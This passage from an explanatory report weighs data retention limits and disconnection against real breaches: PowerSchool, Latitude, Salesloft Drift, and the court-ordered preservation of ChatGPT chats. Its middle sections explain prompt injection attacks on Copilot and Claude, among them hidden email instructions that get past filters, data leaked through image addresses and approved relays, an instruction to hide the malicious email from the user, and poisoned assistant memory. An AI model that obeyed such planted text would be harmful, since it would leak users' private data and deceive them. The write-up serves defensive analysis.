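If the claim is right, some boards lost nothing, however many old records they held, because they had closed a connection they weren't using. That would be the best evidence in this case for disconnection. Somebody at those boards had to switch the connection on before asking for help. This isn't complete protection, because the intruder was active from December 19 to 28, and a board that opened the connection on one random day a month would have had about a one in three chance of opening it during the attack. PowerSchool has since removed the "always on" option.

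### Paying for deletion

PowerSchool paid a ransom in or around January 2025 and told the boards that the thief had deleted the data. On May 4, Toronto, Peel and other boards received a new demand over the same data. PowerSchool says the criminals had shown it a video of the files being erased, though a video can't prove that no other copies exist. It says a rogue member of the group sent the second demand.

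As of November 2025, investigators had no evidence that anyone had published or sold the data. Latitude Financial tells customers that it refused to pay its attacker because payment would not guarantee that the attacker returned or destroyed the data.

A US court sentenced a 19-year-old student to four years in prison in October 2025 for this attack and another. The student had demanded 30 bitcoin, then worth about $2.85 million, or about four cents a person, not to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Toronto's students were around 2% of the total, so deleting every old record there would have made the attack only slightly less attractive. An organization that shares a supplier with thousands of others can reduce its losses by holding less data, but it probably can't make itself less likely to be a victim.

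### What the missing logs hid

CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated for PowerSchool, found that someone had used the same stolen login on PowerSource between August 16 and September 17, 2024, three months before the known theft. It couldn't tell whether this was the person behind the later theft. It also couldn't tell whether that person had taken any student data, because the student databases' logs, which record who logged in, from where, and what they did, didn't go back far enough.

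The victims therefore don't know whether one or two thieves have their data. If someone copied it in August, a ransom paid to the December intruder may not have affected that copy.

Slightly longer log retention would have settled the matter, since only 134 days passed between the first suspicious login and the discovery of the theft. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organizations to keep logs for at least six months, and critical ones for 13 months, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The report doesn't give PowerSchool's retention limit.

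Two Ontario institutions kept their firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of a network, for between one and seven days. PowerSchool told its customers about the theft on January 7, ten days after discovering it, and by then those logs no longer covered any of the attack. All 21 institutions reported finding no sign of the intruder in their own networks, but that means little for these two unless they had other logs to check.

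Data minimization as defined earlier allows for this, since investigating break-ins is a legitimate purpose for keeping data. Applying one retention limit to everything would be a mistake. A login log mostly contains account names, network addresses and times. It needs protection because it can help an intruder work out which accounts are powerful, but leaking it would harm a child much less than leaking a diagnosis. A school could delete a former student's health number on the day the student leaves and still keep the log of who looked at it for another year.

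### Latitude and a ten-year limit

On March 27, 2023, Latitude Financial (2023) announced that thieves had taken about 7.9 million Australian and New Zealand driver's license numbers and 6.1 million other records dating back to at least 2005. People had provided 3.2 million of the license numbers in the previous ten years, so the other 4.7 million were older. Of the other records, 5.7 million dated from before 2013.

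| | Stolen | Older than about ten years | Remaining under a ten-year limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License numbers | 7.9 million | 4.7 million | 3.2 million |
| Other records | 6.1 million | 5.7 million | 0.4 million |
| Total | 14.0 million | 10.4 million | 3.6 million |

Deleting information ten years after a person supplied it would have removed about 74% of what the thieves took from Latitude. This figure leaves out 53,000 passport numbers because Latitude did not give their ages, but they are too few to change the result.

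Latitude was part of GE Money until 2015, and the old customer records passed to it in the sale, as CHOICE's *Why does a business I left years ago still have my data?* (2024) explains. All 10.4 million of the older records predate the Latitude name. The sale would have been a natural time to sort through them, since somebody had to decide what to transfer.

Latitude may not have known exactly what data it held. It first put the number of people affected at about 330,000, then raised the count to more than 14 million records a week later, according to ITPro's *Latitude Financial's data policies questioned after more than 14 million records stolen*. The increase is weak evidence by itself, because forensic reviews often find more than a first look does. Michael Queenan, who runs the data company Nephos Technologies, told ITPro that the old data was most likely on older or less secure systems.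 He was guessing, but the problem he described is common, and an organization can't apply a retention limit to a database it has forgotten.

The reduction in harm would probably have been smaller than 74%, because many of the old details had lost value, though the birth dates had not. Queenan noted that people must renew identity documents about every ten years. Many of the addresses and phone numbers must also be out of date.

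### The seven years that the law required

A lender can't delete everything when a customer leaves. AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering regulator, says financial businesses there have to keep transaction records for seven years. The law firm Macpherson Kelley says Latitude had a legal duty to keep customer data for seven years, and criticizes the company for keeping former customers' data longer.

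The duty may cover some of the 74%, even though seven years is less than ten, because the period for a customer's identity records begins when the relationship ends. The Queensland Law Society's *Your Retention Schedule* explains this to law firms subject to the same kind of duty. If someone showed a license to open an account in 2006 and closed the account in 2018, the lender must keep the identity record until 2025.

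Some of the 10.4 million old records may therefore have belonged to people who were still customers or had left recently, and deleting those records ten years after collection would have broken the law. If one old record in five belonged to these people, a lawful policy could have removed 8.3 million records, or 59% of the total. If half did, it could have removed 5.2 million, or 37%. Latitude's announcement doesn't separate current from former customers. A simple ten-year rule would have removed 74% of the total, but a policy of deleting everything the law allowed might have removed less.

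It could also be higher, because a lender that deleted records as soon as the seven years were up would have removed some that were less than ten years old. If the newer records were spread evenly over the decade and none belonged to current or recent customers, a seven-year limit would have removed about 11.5 million records, or 82%.

Australian privacy law also requires businesses to take "reasonable steps" to destroy or anonymize personal information they no longer need. Companies therefore have a definite minimum period for keeping records but only a vague maximum, and keeping everything is the easiest way to be sure of meeting the minimum.

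Latitude was not the only company to keep old customer records. CHOICE interviewed a man whose details were stolen from the lender Firstmac in 2024, although he had not had an account there since 2012. Thieves had also taken his data from the pension fund NGS Super, which he left in 2016 and which told him about its breach in March 2023. A seven-year limit on keeping records would have protected him at Firstmac but perhaps not at NGS, where the seven years were only just running out.

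The privacy regulators of Australia and New Zealand opened a joint investigation of Latitude on May 10, 2023, their first together, but reserved the right to reach separate outcomes, according to the Australian regulator (OAIC, 2023). They were examining, among other things, whether Latitude had taken reasonable steps to destroy information it no longer required. The investigation was still under way on December 2, 2025, according to a letter from New Zealand's regulator (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Official Information Act Request*, 2025). On September 25, 2026, the Australian regulator published a statement about its action over the breach, with information for the people affected. The statement's entry in the OAIC's *Media centre* doesn't indicate whether Latitude broke the law.

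### What an AI agent would have changed

The percentages above would be the same for any attacker who takes everything. The PowerSchool intruder used a simple script to take everything in two tables, so an AI agent could not have taken more from them.

PowerSchool told OIPC Alberta that there was no evidence of theft from any other table in the student databases, but an agent with the same login could have searched the rest of each database for anything valuable. It could also have read the principals' notes and picked out the families with the most to fear from publication. In Toronto, those notes were about students enrolled since 2017, so a ten-year retention limit would not have removed any of them. Limiting what staff write down and how long they keep it after a student leaves would protect better against such a thief than deleting a million old addresses.

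If AI makes break-ins more frequent, the number of records a given limit saves each year grows in proportion, as in the simple model of expected loss. But 74% and 84% are probably higher than most organizations could expect. Both breaches drew attention partly because the data was so old, and a company founded eight years ago would gain nothing from a ten-year limit. Estimating a typical effect would require the ages of stolen records from many breaches, including small ones. Latitude published that information within two weeks of disclosing its attack, so it seems reasonable to expect it from other organizations.

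## EchoLeak and other leaks through AI assistants

An AI assistant that reads a company's mail and files already has the kind of access the PowerSchool thief needed a stolen login to get, and an outsider can give it text to read by sending an email. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak, which let one email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, send private data to a stranger. The user didn't have to click a link or even open the email.

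### How prompt injection works

When an employee asks Copilot about a project, it searches the employee's mail and files and gives a language model the question along with the passages it finds. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model use facts that weren't in its training data. But outsiders wrote some of the retrieved passages, and a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions hidden in an email.

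Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term in 2022, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. A website can guard against SQL injection by checking that the input has the expected format, but Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

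### One email and no clicks

EchoLeak needed planted text that got past Microsoft's filter, a search that brought the text to the model, and a way to get data out of the company.

Microsoft screened incoming text for prompt injection, but Aim's researchers got past the filter by writing the email as if to a human colleague and never mentioning AI. The attack then required only that the user ask Copilot an ordinary question to which the email seemed relevant. To make that likely, the researchers filled the email with passages on topics that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each one, as Willison (2025) describes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*.

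The instructions told Copilot to pick the most sensitive item in the text it was working on and put it in the web address of an image. Office programs load images automatically, so the request for the image carried the data to whoever ran the server. Microsoft had two barriers against this. One removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The other allowed images only from approved sites, but those included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any address it received, and this service relayed the data. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the user had no sign that an outsider was involved.

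Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that any attacker used it. SecurityWeek reported in *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

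That score doesn't measure how much data an attacker could have taken. Each answer could probably leak only about a page of text, because a web address holds a few thousand characters in practice. That is enough for a password or the price in a planned takeover, but copying a database the size of Toronto's student records this way would take an enormous number of questions.

### Whether patching ended the problem

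Researchers have kept finding similar flaws in Copilot since Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

| Flaw | Version of Copilot | How the instructions arrived | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 | Email | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Personal | Link the user clicks | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Enterprise Search | Link the user clicks | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Personal | Link the user clicks, or a web page | August 2026 |
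| ReLeak (three routes) | Microsoft 365 | Email | September and November 2026 |

The security company Varonis reported Reprompt, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on January 13, 2026, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*. As soon as a user clicked a web link, Copilot ran text inside the link as a command. A safeguard removed private data from Copilot's first web request but not from later ones, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. Varonis' *Reprompt* says the flaw did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

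Five months after that fix, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described the same weakness in the business version. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address. The browser requested the image before a safeguard could turn it into harmless text. Microsoft's search engine Bing, an approved site, then passed the request on to the attacker, as Teams had done in EchoLeak before Microsoft closed that relay.

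Microsoft marked SearchLeak as critical too, but gave it a severity score of only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). An organization that ranks risks by these scores would have put SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, though both exposed the same kinds of data.

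*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click from the user. The same team exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and now says "too little progress has been made" (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the environment where that code runs, but the block failed (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*).

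The same weaknesses keep recurring in Copilot because each patch closed one route but left the model unable to distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. The next researcher only had to find another route. This pattern is better evidence of a security problem than the growing list of flaws, which could grow without Copilot becoming less safe. More people now look for such flaws, and Varonis and Cato Networks, the company behind ReLeak, sell security products and benefit from the publicity.

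Nobody has reported a real attack using any of the five flaws, but the lack of reports doesn't rule one out, because such an attack would be hard to detect. In *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis explains that the request carrying the stolen data looks the same on the network as Copilot's request for any other page.

Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, 135 days to fix Reprompt and about eight months to fix CoSnitch, and each flaw existed for some time before anyone reported it. Customers couldn't repair Copilot themselves because it runs on Microsoft's servers, so until Microsoft fixed each flaw, they could only limit what Copilot could read and do.

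### Three conditions for a leak

Willison argues that an AI tool can leak private data to an outsider only if it has access to private data, reads text that an outsider could have written, and can send information out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. For example, if an assistant reads confidential files and outside mail but can't send anything, it may give wrong answers, but it can't pass the data to an outsider. Similarly, an assistant that browses the web for a company but can't open the company's files has none of their contents to leak.

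Data minimization reduces the private data an AI assistant can reach, and disconnection limits how that data can get out. An office assistant with no private data would be nearly useless, so in practice minimization makes a leak smaller but not less likely. An organization can minimize without deleting anything by narrowing what the assistant can access. Disconnection can close off every way out, for instance if the model runs inside a network with no internet connection.

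*Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that made Copilot change the figures in a report. Copilot then copied the instructions into the finished file, which could infect the next document. Two fixes had not closed the underlying flaw. The attack corrupts data without sending any out, so blocking outbound data does not stop it.

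Willison's condition also covers only thefts in which someone misleads the AI, but an AI tool's access to data can be dangerous even if nobody gives it a false instruction.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat tool that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection uses an access token, a string of characters that lets one program into another without a password. Thieves obtained Drift's tokens and used them between August 8 and 18, 2025, to copy data from hundreds of Salesforce customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). They did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce, and they did not need to trick the chatbot because the tokens alone gave them access.

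The thieves mainly wanted more credentials. Google's investigators found that they searched the copied data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud service and Snowflake, a company that stores business data. Decipher's *UNC6395 expands data theft campaign to email OAuth tokens* (2025) reports that the thieves also used tokens for a related email tool to get into the Google Workspace accounts of a small number of customers. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft told customers in an early alert to reconnect Drift but did not say that tokens had been stolen.

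Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually detailed account of its own losses. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days working out what was there and how much data could be exported at once. On August 17 the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem six days later.

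Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had pasted them in while explaining technical problems. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 access tokens for its own services and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of those tokens and did not report how many were still valid. The count leaves out passwords and keys for other companies' services, so Cloudflare told its customers to replace any credentials they had ever shared in a case.

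Cloudflare also didn't publish the ages of the cases, so nobody can calculate how much data a retention limit would have protected, although that calculation is possible for Latitude. But Cloudflare could have removed the keys without a retention limit. Support staff usually don't need a working key to solve a problem, and they don't need it afterward. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote programs that search case text for strings that look like keys. The same programs could have checked each case as it arrived, deleted any key and sent the customer a notice to cancel it.

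The scope of access mattered at least as much. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. A tool for that may need to create cases, but it hardly needs to export every old one. The thief could use the token to export old cases and to list every type of record in the system. If the token had only allowed creating cases, the thief could not have used it to copy any data.

Cloudflare disconnected every outside tool from Salesforce, then reconnected them one at a time with new tokens and stricter controls. It now replaces the tokens weekly. The thief copied the cases about four and a half days after first logging in, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the two events. A thief who still had access to Salesloft's systems might have stolen the new token too.

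### Testing the remedies

Organizations can respond to these leaks in several ways, and the table applies each one to the cases above.

| Remedy | EchoLeak and ReLeak | SearchLeak | Salesloft Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking all outbound requests by the assistant | Stops the leak | Stops the leak | No effect |
| Excluding outside mail | Stops the leak | No effect | No effect |
| Keeping untrusted text apart from private data | Stops the leak if the separation holds | Works only if it covers text in links | No effect |
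| Narrowing the access scope | Smaller loss | Smaller loss | Smaller loss |
| Deleting old mail or support cases | Smaller loss | Smaller loss, except for new mail | Smaller loss |

Only the two forms of minimization help in every case, and neither prevents a leak completely.

**Better filters.** Many companies sell filters that detect prompt injection, often claiming to catch around 95% of attacks. Willison considers that far too low, because an attacker can keep trying. The table shows the chance that at least one email gets through, assuming each email's chance is independent of the others.

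| Share of attacks the filter catches | 1 email | 20 emails | 100 emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Identical emails would mostly succeed or fail together, so the attacker would have to vary the wording. An attacker with a Copilot subscription could also test emails in advance and send only one that works.

Newer defenses do much better in tests. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* covers an evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. Auto mode screens an AI agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and if repeats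 of a scenario tend to end the same way, that limit rises to about 4%.

Anthropic also had 1,053 paid developers work through a session in which one request for approval was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions. Automatic screening is therefore much safer than relying on people to read every request, and it interrupts them less. These tests covered programming tools, though, and an office assistant reads far more mail from strangers. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch an instruction to install a harmful program if the installation looked like a normal part of the job.

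**Blocking the way out.** Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three conditions to remove without making the tool much less useful. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the web requests that ChatGPT can make. The limits are fixed rules, so planted text can't get the model to bypass them. OpenAI warns that planted text can still make answers wrong. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode gives up some functionality and suits people at higher risk, not everyone.

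Partial blocks have failed repeatedly. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's file storage service, so researchers got Cowork to upload a victim's files to an attacker's account there. Without approval, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email only its own user, but opening one of those emails could load images from an outside server. Data can leak through an approved site if a stranger can collect it there or have it passed on.

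Even a choice between links can carry data. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul, a researcher, got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Claude could not put private data in a web address, but it could follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and planted instructions for Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links. Sending a 12-letter name by this method takes 12 page visits. That is too slow for copying a customer database but quick enough for stealing a password, so limiting the volume of outgoing data protects large databases much better than it protects short secrets.

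Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside the organization. Reddy and Gujral note that this makes Copilot less useful, since it may ignore relevant information. An engineer who mostly writes to colleagues would notice little difference, but a salesperson's Copilot could no longer use the customer correspondence that makes it worth having.

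Outsiders' text also reaches AI assistants in other ways. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's AI agent, researchers planted the instructions in a form on a company's public website. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) used a document to get continuing control of a user's Copilot session, and could then send questions and read the answers one at a time. An employee may turn an outside email into an internal one by forwarding it to a colleague.

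**Keeping untrusted text apart.** Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text with labels and telling the model never to follow instructions between them. This keeps the information available, but models don't reliably ignore instructions in labeled text. A stricter design would never give the model outside text and private files at the same time. The assistant could summarize a customer's email or search the company's contracts, but it couldn't check the email against the contract, which is the kind of task people want it for.

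Microsoft 365 Copilot can read whatever its user can read, so SearchLeak could reach salary files or acquisition plans if the victim had permission to open them. Varonis recommends connecting an assistant only to the programs that people actively use. Someone who asks Copilot mainly about meetings could connect it only to their calendar. They would notice when it couldn't answer other questions, and could easily restore access if the assistant became too limited.

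**Deleting old mail.** Deletion works less well against these leaks than against a thief who copies everything. If an organization deletes everything older than two years from a mailbox holding ten years of mail, it removes 80% of the messages. But an attacker who can have Copilot search the mailbox for passwords needs to find only one. If the mailbox contained one password at a random date, deletion would have an 80% chance of removing it. The chance of removing every password falls to 33% with five passwords and 11% with ten. Searching for messages that contain passwords and deleting those first would protect the mailbox better than any date limit.

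A retention limit also can't remove email that has just arrived. In Varonis' demonstration of SearchLeak, the stolen email title contained a security code, which is useful only for a short time. Sending such codes to a phone app instead of by email would keep Copilot from accessing them.

The assistant also stores data. Deleting an email does not delete a Copilot chat that quoted it, and the AI provider may keep that chat. CoSnitch could also write an attacker's instructions into Copilot's memory, a store of notes about the user that carries over between chats. Those notes had no expiry date and survived password changes, so they would affect every later conversation unless the user found and deleted them. A 30-day limit on such notes would have shortened the attack, but the user would also have had to repeat their preferences to Copilot every month.

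## The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. From May 13 to September 26, 2025, a US court order stopped the company from doing this for most of its customers. The order came from a copyright lawsuit, and very few of the people whose chats it covered had any connection to the dispute.

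The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other publishers later joined. The plaintiffs wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to see how often it reproduced or replaced their journalism. In January 2025 they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of those records.

### The preservation order

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't told her whether it would keep any of these chats without an order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then directed it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a privacy law might require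 deletion.

OpenAI kept users' deleted chats for about three weeks before telling them on June 5 that it was doing so, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege*. OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI also argued that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their content, and that building a system to retain the data would take months, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*.

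District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some users probably did, but people also delete chats about their health, money or marriage, and the order did not distinguish between them.

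The order did not affect every product. The table is based on OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which also gives the company's usual retention periods.

| Product | Usual retention | Effect of the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | OpenAI kept deleted chats |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides, then up to 30 days | OpenAI kept deleted chats |
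| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide, then up to 30 days | Exempt |
| API (access for other companies' software) | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | OpenAI kept the logs |
| API with zero data retention | None | Nothing to keep |

OpenAI may keep deleted chats for longer than 30 days for legal or security reasons. It does not train models on business customers' data by default, and consumers can choose in their settings whether it trains on theirs. Deleting a chat does not undo training that already used it.

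The order didn't affect Enterprise customers or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI stores Enterprise chats, but the court clarified on May 27 that its order didn't include them, though another judge could include them. Under a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI never logs the customer's prompts or the model's answers, so it had no logs to preserve.

The order greatly increased the amount of data at risk for people who deleted their chats. Suppose someone had three chats a day and deleted each one immediately. OpenAI would normally hold at most about 90, a month's worth. By September 26 it would have held about 500, including chats already waiting for deletion on May 13, which the order also covered. That would explain why OpenAI describes the preserved data as dating from April.

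An agreement between the two sides ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, including those users had deleted that summer, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The agreement includes no reason for this exception, though European law gives people a right to have their data erased. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, many of them small news sites.

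OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access the remaining chats, and only to meet legal obligations. This reduces the risk of theft, but the chats would be at no risk if the court had let the company delete them.

### The 20 million chats that users had not deleted

The publishers also wanted to read ordinary chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and the publishers accepted.

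In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this in November because the other chats could also show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected it well enough. He also noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped.

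Stein reviewed Wang's rulings for error rather than deciding the question afresh, and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another magistrate judge might therefore reach a different result on similar facts and also be upheld.

The sample left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Deletion therefore protected someone who discussed an illness with ChatGPT in 2023 and deleted the chat that year, because it might have been included if they had kept it. The oldest chats in the sample were about three years old when OpenAI handed it over.

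OpenAI could also have set a time limit for chats that users hadn't deleted, but the benefit would have depended on the date of the lawsuit, because a company generally can't keep deleting relevant evidence once it has been sued. The Times sued in late December 2023, a year after the start of the sample's 24-month date range. With a one-year limit, OpenAI would still have had almost every chat from that first year. A 30-day limit would have removed about the first 12 months of chats. The two sides were already fighting over questions like whether OpenAI could have kept deleting chats after the lawsuit began.

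Offline storage can keep out a remote intruder, but it didn't protect OpenAI's logs from the court, because a judge can order the owner to retrieve the data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it had to retrieve the chats from an offline system and process them by hand, which would take about 12 weeks for 20 million chats and 36 weeks for 120 million. In the same dispute, OpenAI warned that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach.

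### More copies and more demands in 2026

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as anonymous and recently discovered. The chats predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

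Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that, according to the publishers, OpenAI had assembled the larger collection before the Times sued and used it internally to study copyright infringement. If so, the collection is an example of a copy made for a legitimate purpose but unknown to people outside the project. Deleting the original chat might not remove such a copy, particularly once nobody can tell whose chat it was.

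Anonymizing the chats caused another dispute. Сизов reports that the sample of 20 million chats, which OpenAI supplied in December 2025, allegedly had so many passages blacked out that the court called it unusable. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the order, masked private information and set up controls to limit copying and printing. Names and phone numbers are fairly easy to remove, but a long conversation about a rare illness, a small town and a particular employer can identify a person even without them. Removing all such details also removes much of what the publishers wanted to study.

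In January 2026 the publishers also asked for sanctions against OpenAI and for access to what may be millions of deleted conversations (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). In July they filed a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In it, they accuse the company of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November the publishers were waiting for a decision on whether the judge could settle the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

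These accusations are one side's account, but they show that deleting data carries a legal risk. A company that has deleted records on a fixed schedule from the start can explain why one is missing. If it keeps deleting after someone sues, or only starts then, the deletion can look like destroying evidence.

OpenAI says that Anthropic, another AI company, was willing to produce five million user conversations in a different lawsuit, and that both Wang and the Times relied on this example.

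### Leaks of stored chats

In the copyright case, the chats went to lawyers under a confidentiality order. Other stored chats have had less protection. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, an AI service, had left 17.6 million files exposed in online storage. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), and business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied the files. The chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, so a company could easily overlook them when deciding what to delete.

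In a larger test of what happens to secrets inside prompts, the security researcher HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as a password or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. The team sent each secret to only one provider, so if anyone tried to use it, the team could tell which provider had received it. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test exposed breaches at three providers that didn't know about them, and that some resellers recorded prompts and ignored privacy settings.

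*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarizes the results, which the security company Dragos published. Strangers opened the planted web addresses and used the Amazon keys. Some companies that run AI models for online marketplaces had also accessed customers' prompts without authorization. When a stranger uses a secret, somebody has read the prompt, but they may have intercepted it on arrival, and retention limits help only with stored logs.

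Prompts can also leak before they reach the provider's logs. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including some for health, legal and educational questions. They modified a web browser to trace each outgoing piece of data to the user action that triggered it. Half of the sites sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words. Many also sent the user's email address, which lets a tracker connect a conversation to a person. If the chatbot company later deletes the chat, the tracking company still has its copy.

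### Ways to store nothing

A retention limit is a promise to delete data later, but the data can outlast the limit because of a court order, a change of policy or a forgotten copy. A zero-retention agreement avoids this problem by leaving no log. The provider's computers still have to process each prompt, though, so an intruder who is already inside can copy new prompts as they arrive. The customer usually has to trust the provider as well, and Moore's test of resellers showed that some companies don't honor their privacy settings. The customer's own software may also save the conversation, and a court or a thief can then get it from the customer.

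With on-device processing, the model runs on the user's computer or phone, so no prompt goes to a provider. A court can't order an AI company to hand over a conversation it never received. The user has to accept a smaller model or buy powerful hardware, and any history the device saves is only as safe as the device. On-device processing suits a doctor summarizing notes better than a company that wants the strongest model to review its contracts.

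OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it was developing client-side encryption for ChatGPT, in which the user's device would hold the key and even OpenAI couldn't read the messages. This would protect stored chats well, since a court could obtain only scrambled text from the company. The announcement doesn't explain how the encryption would protect a chat in progress, since the model must process readable text to answer.

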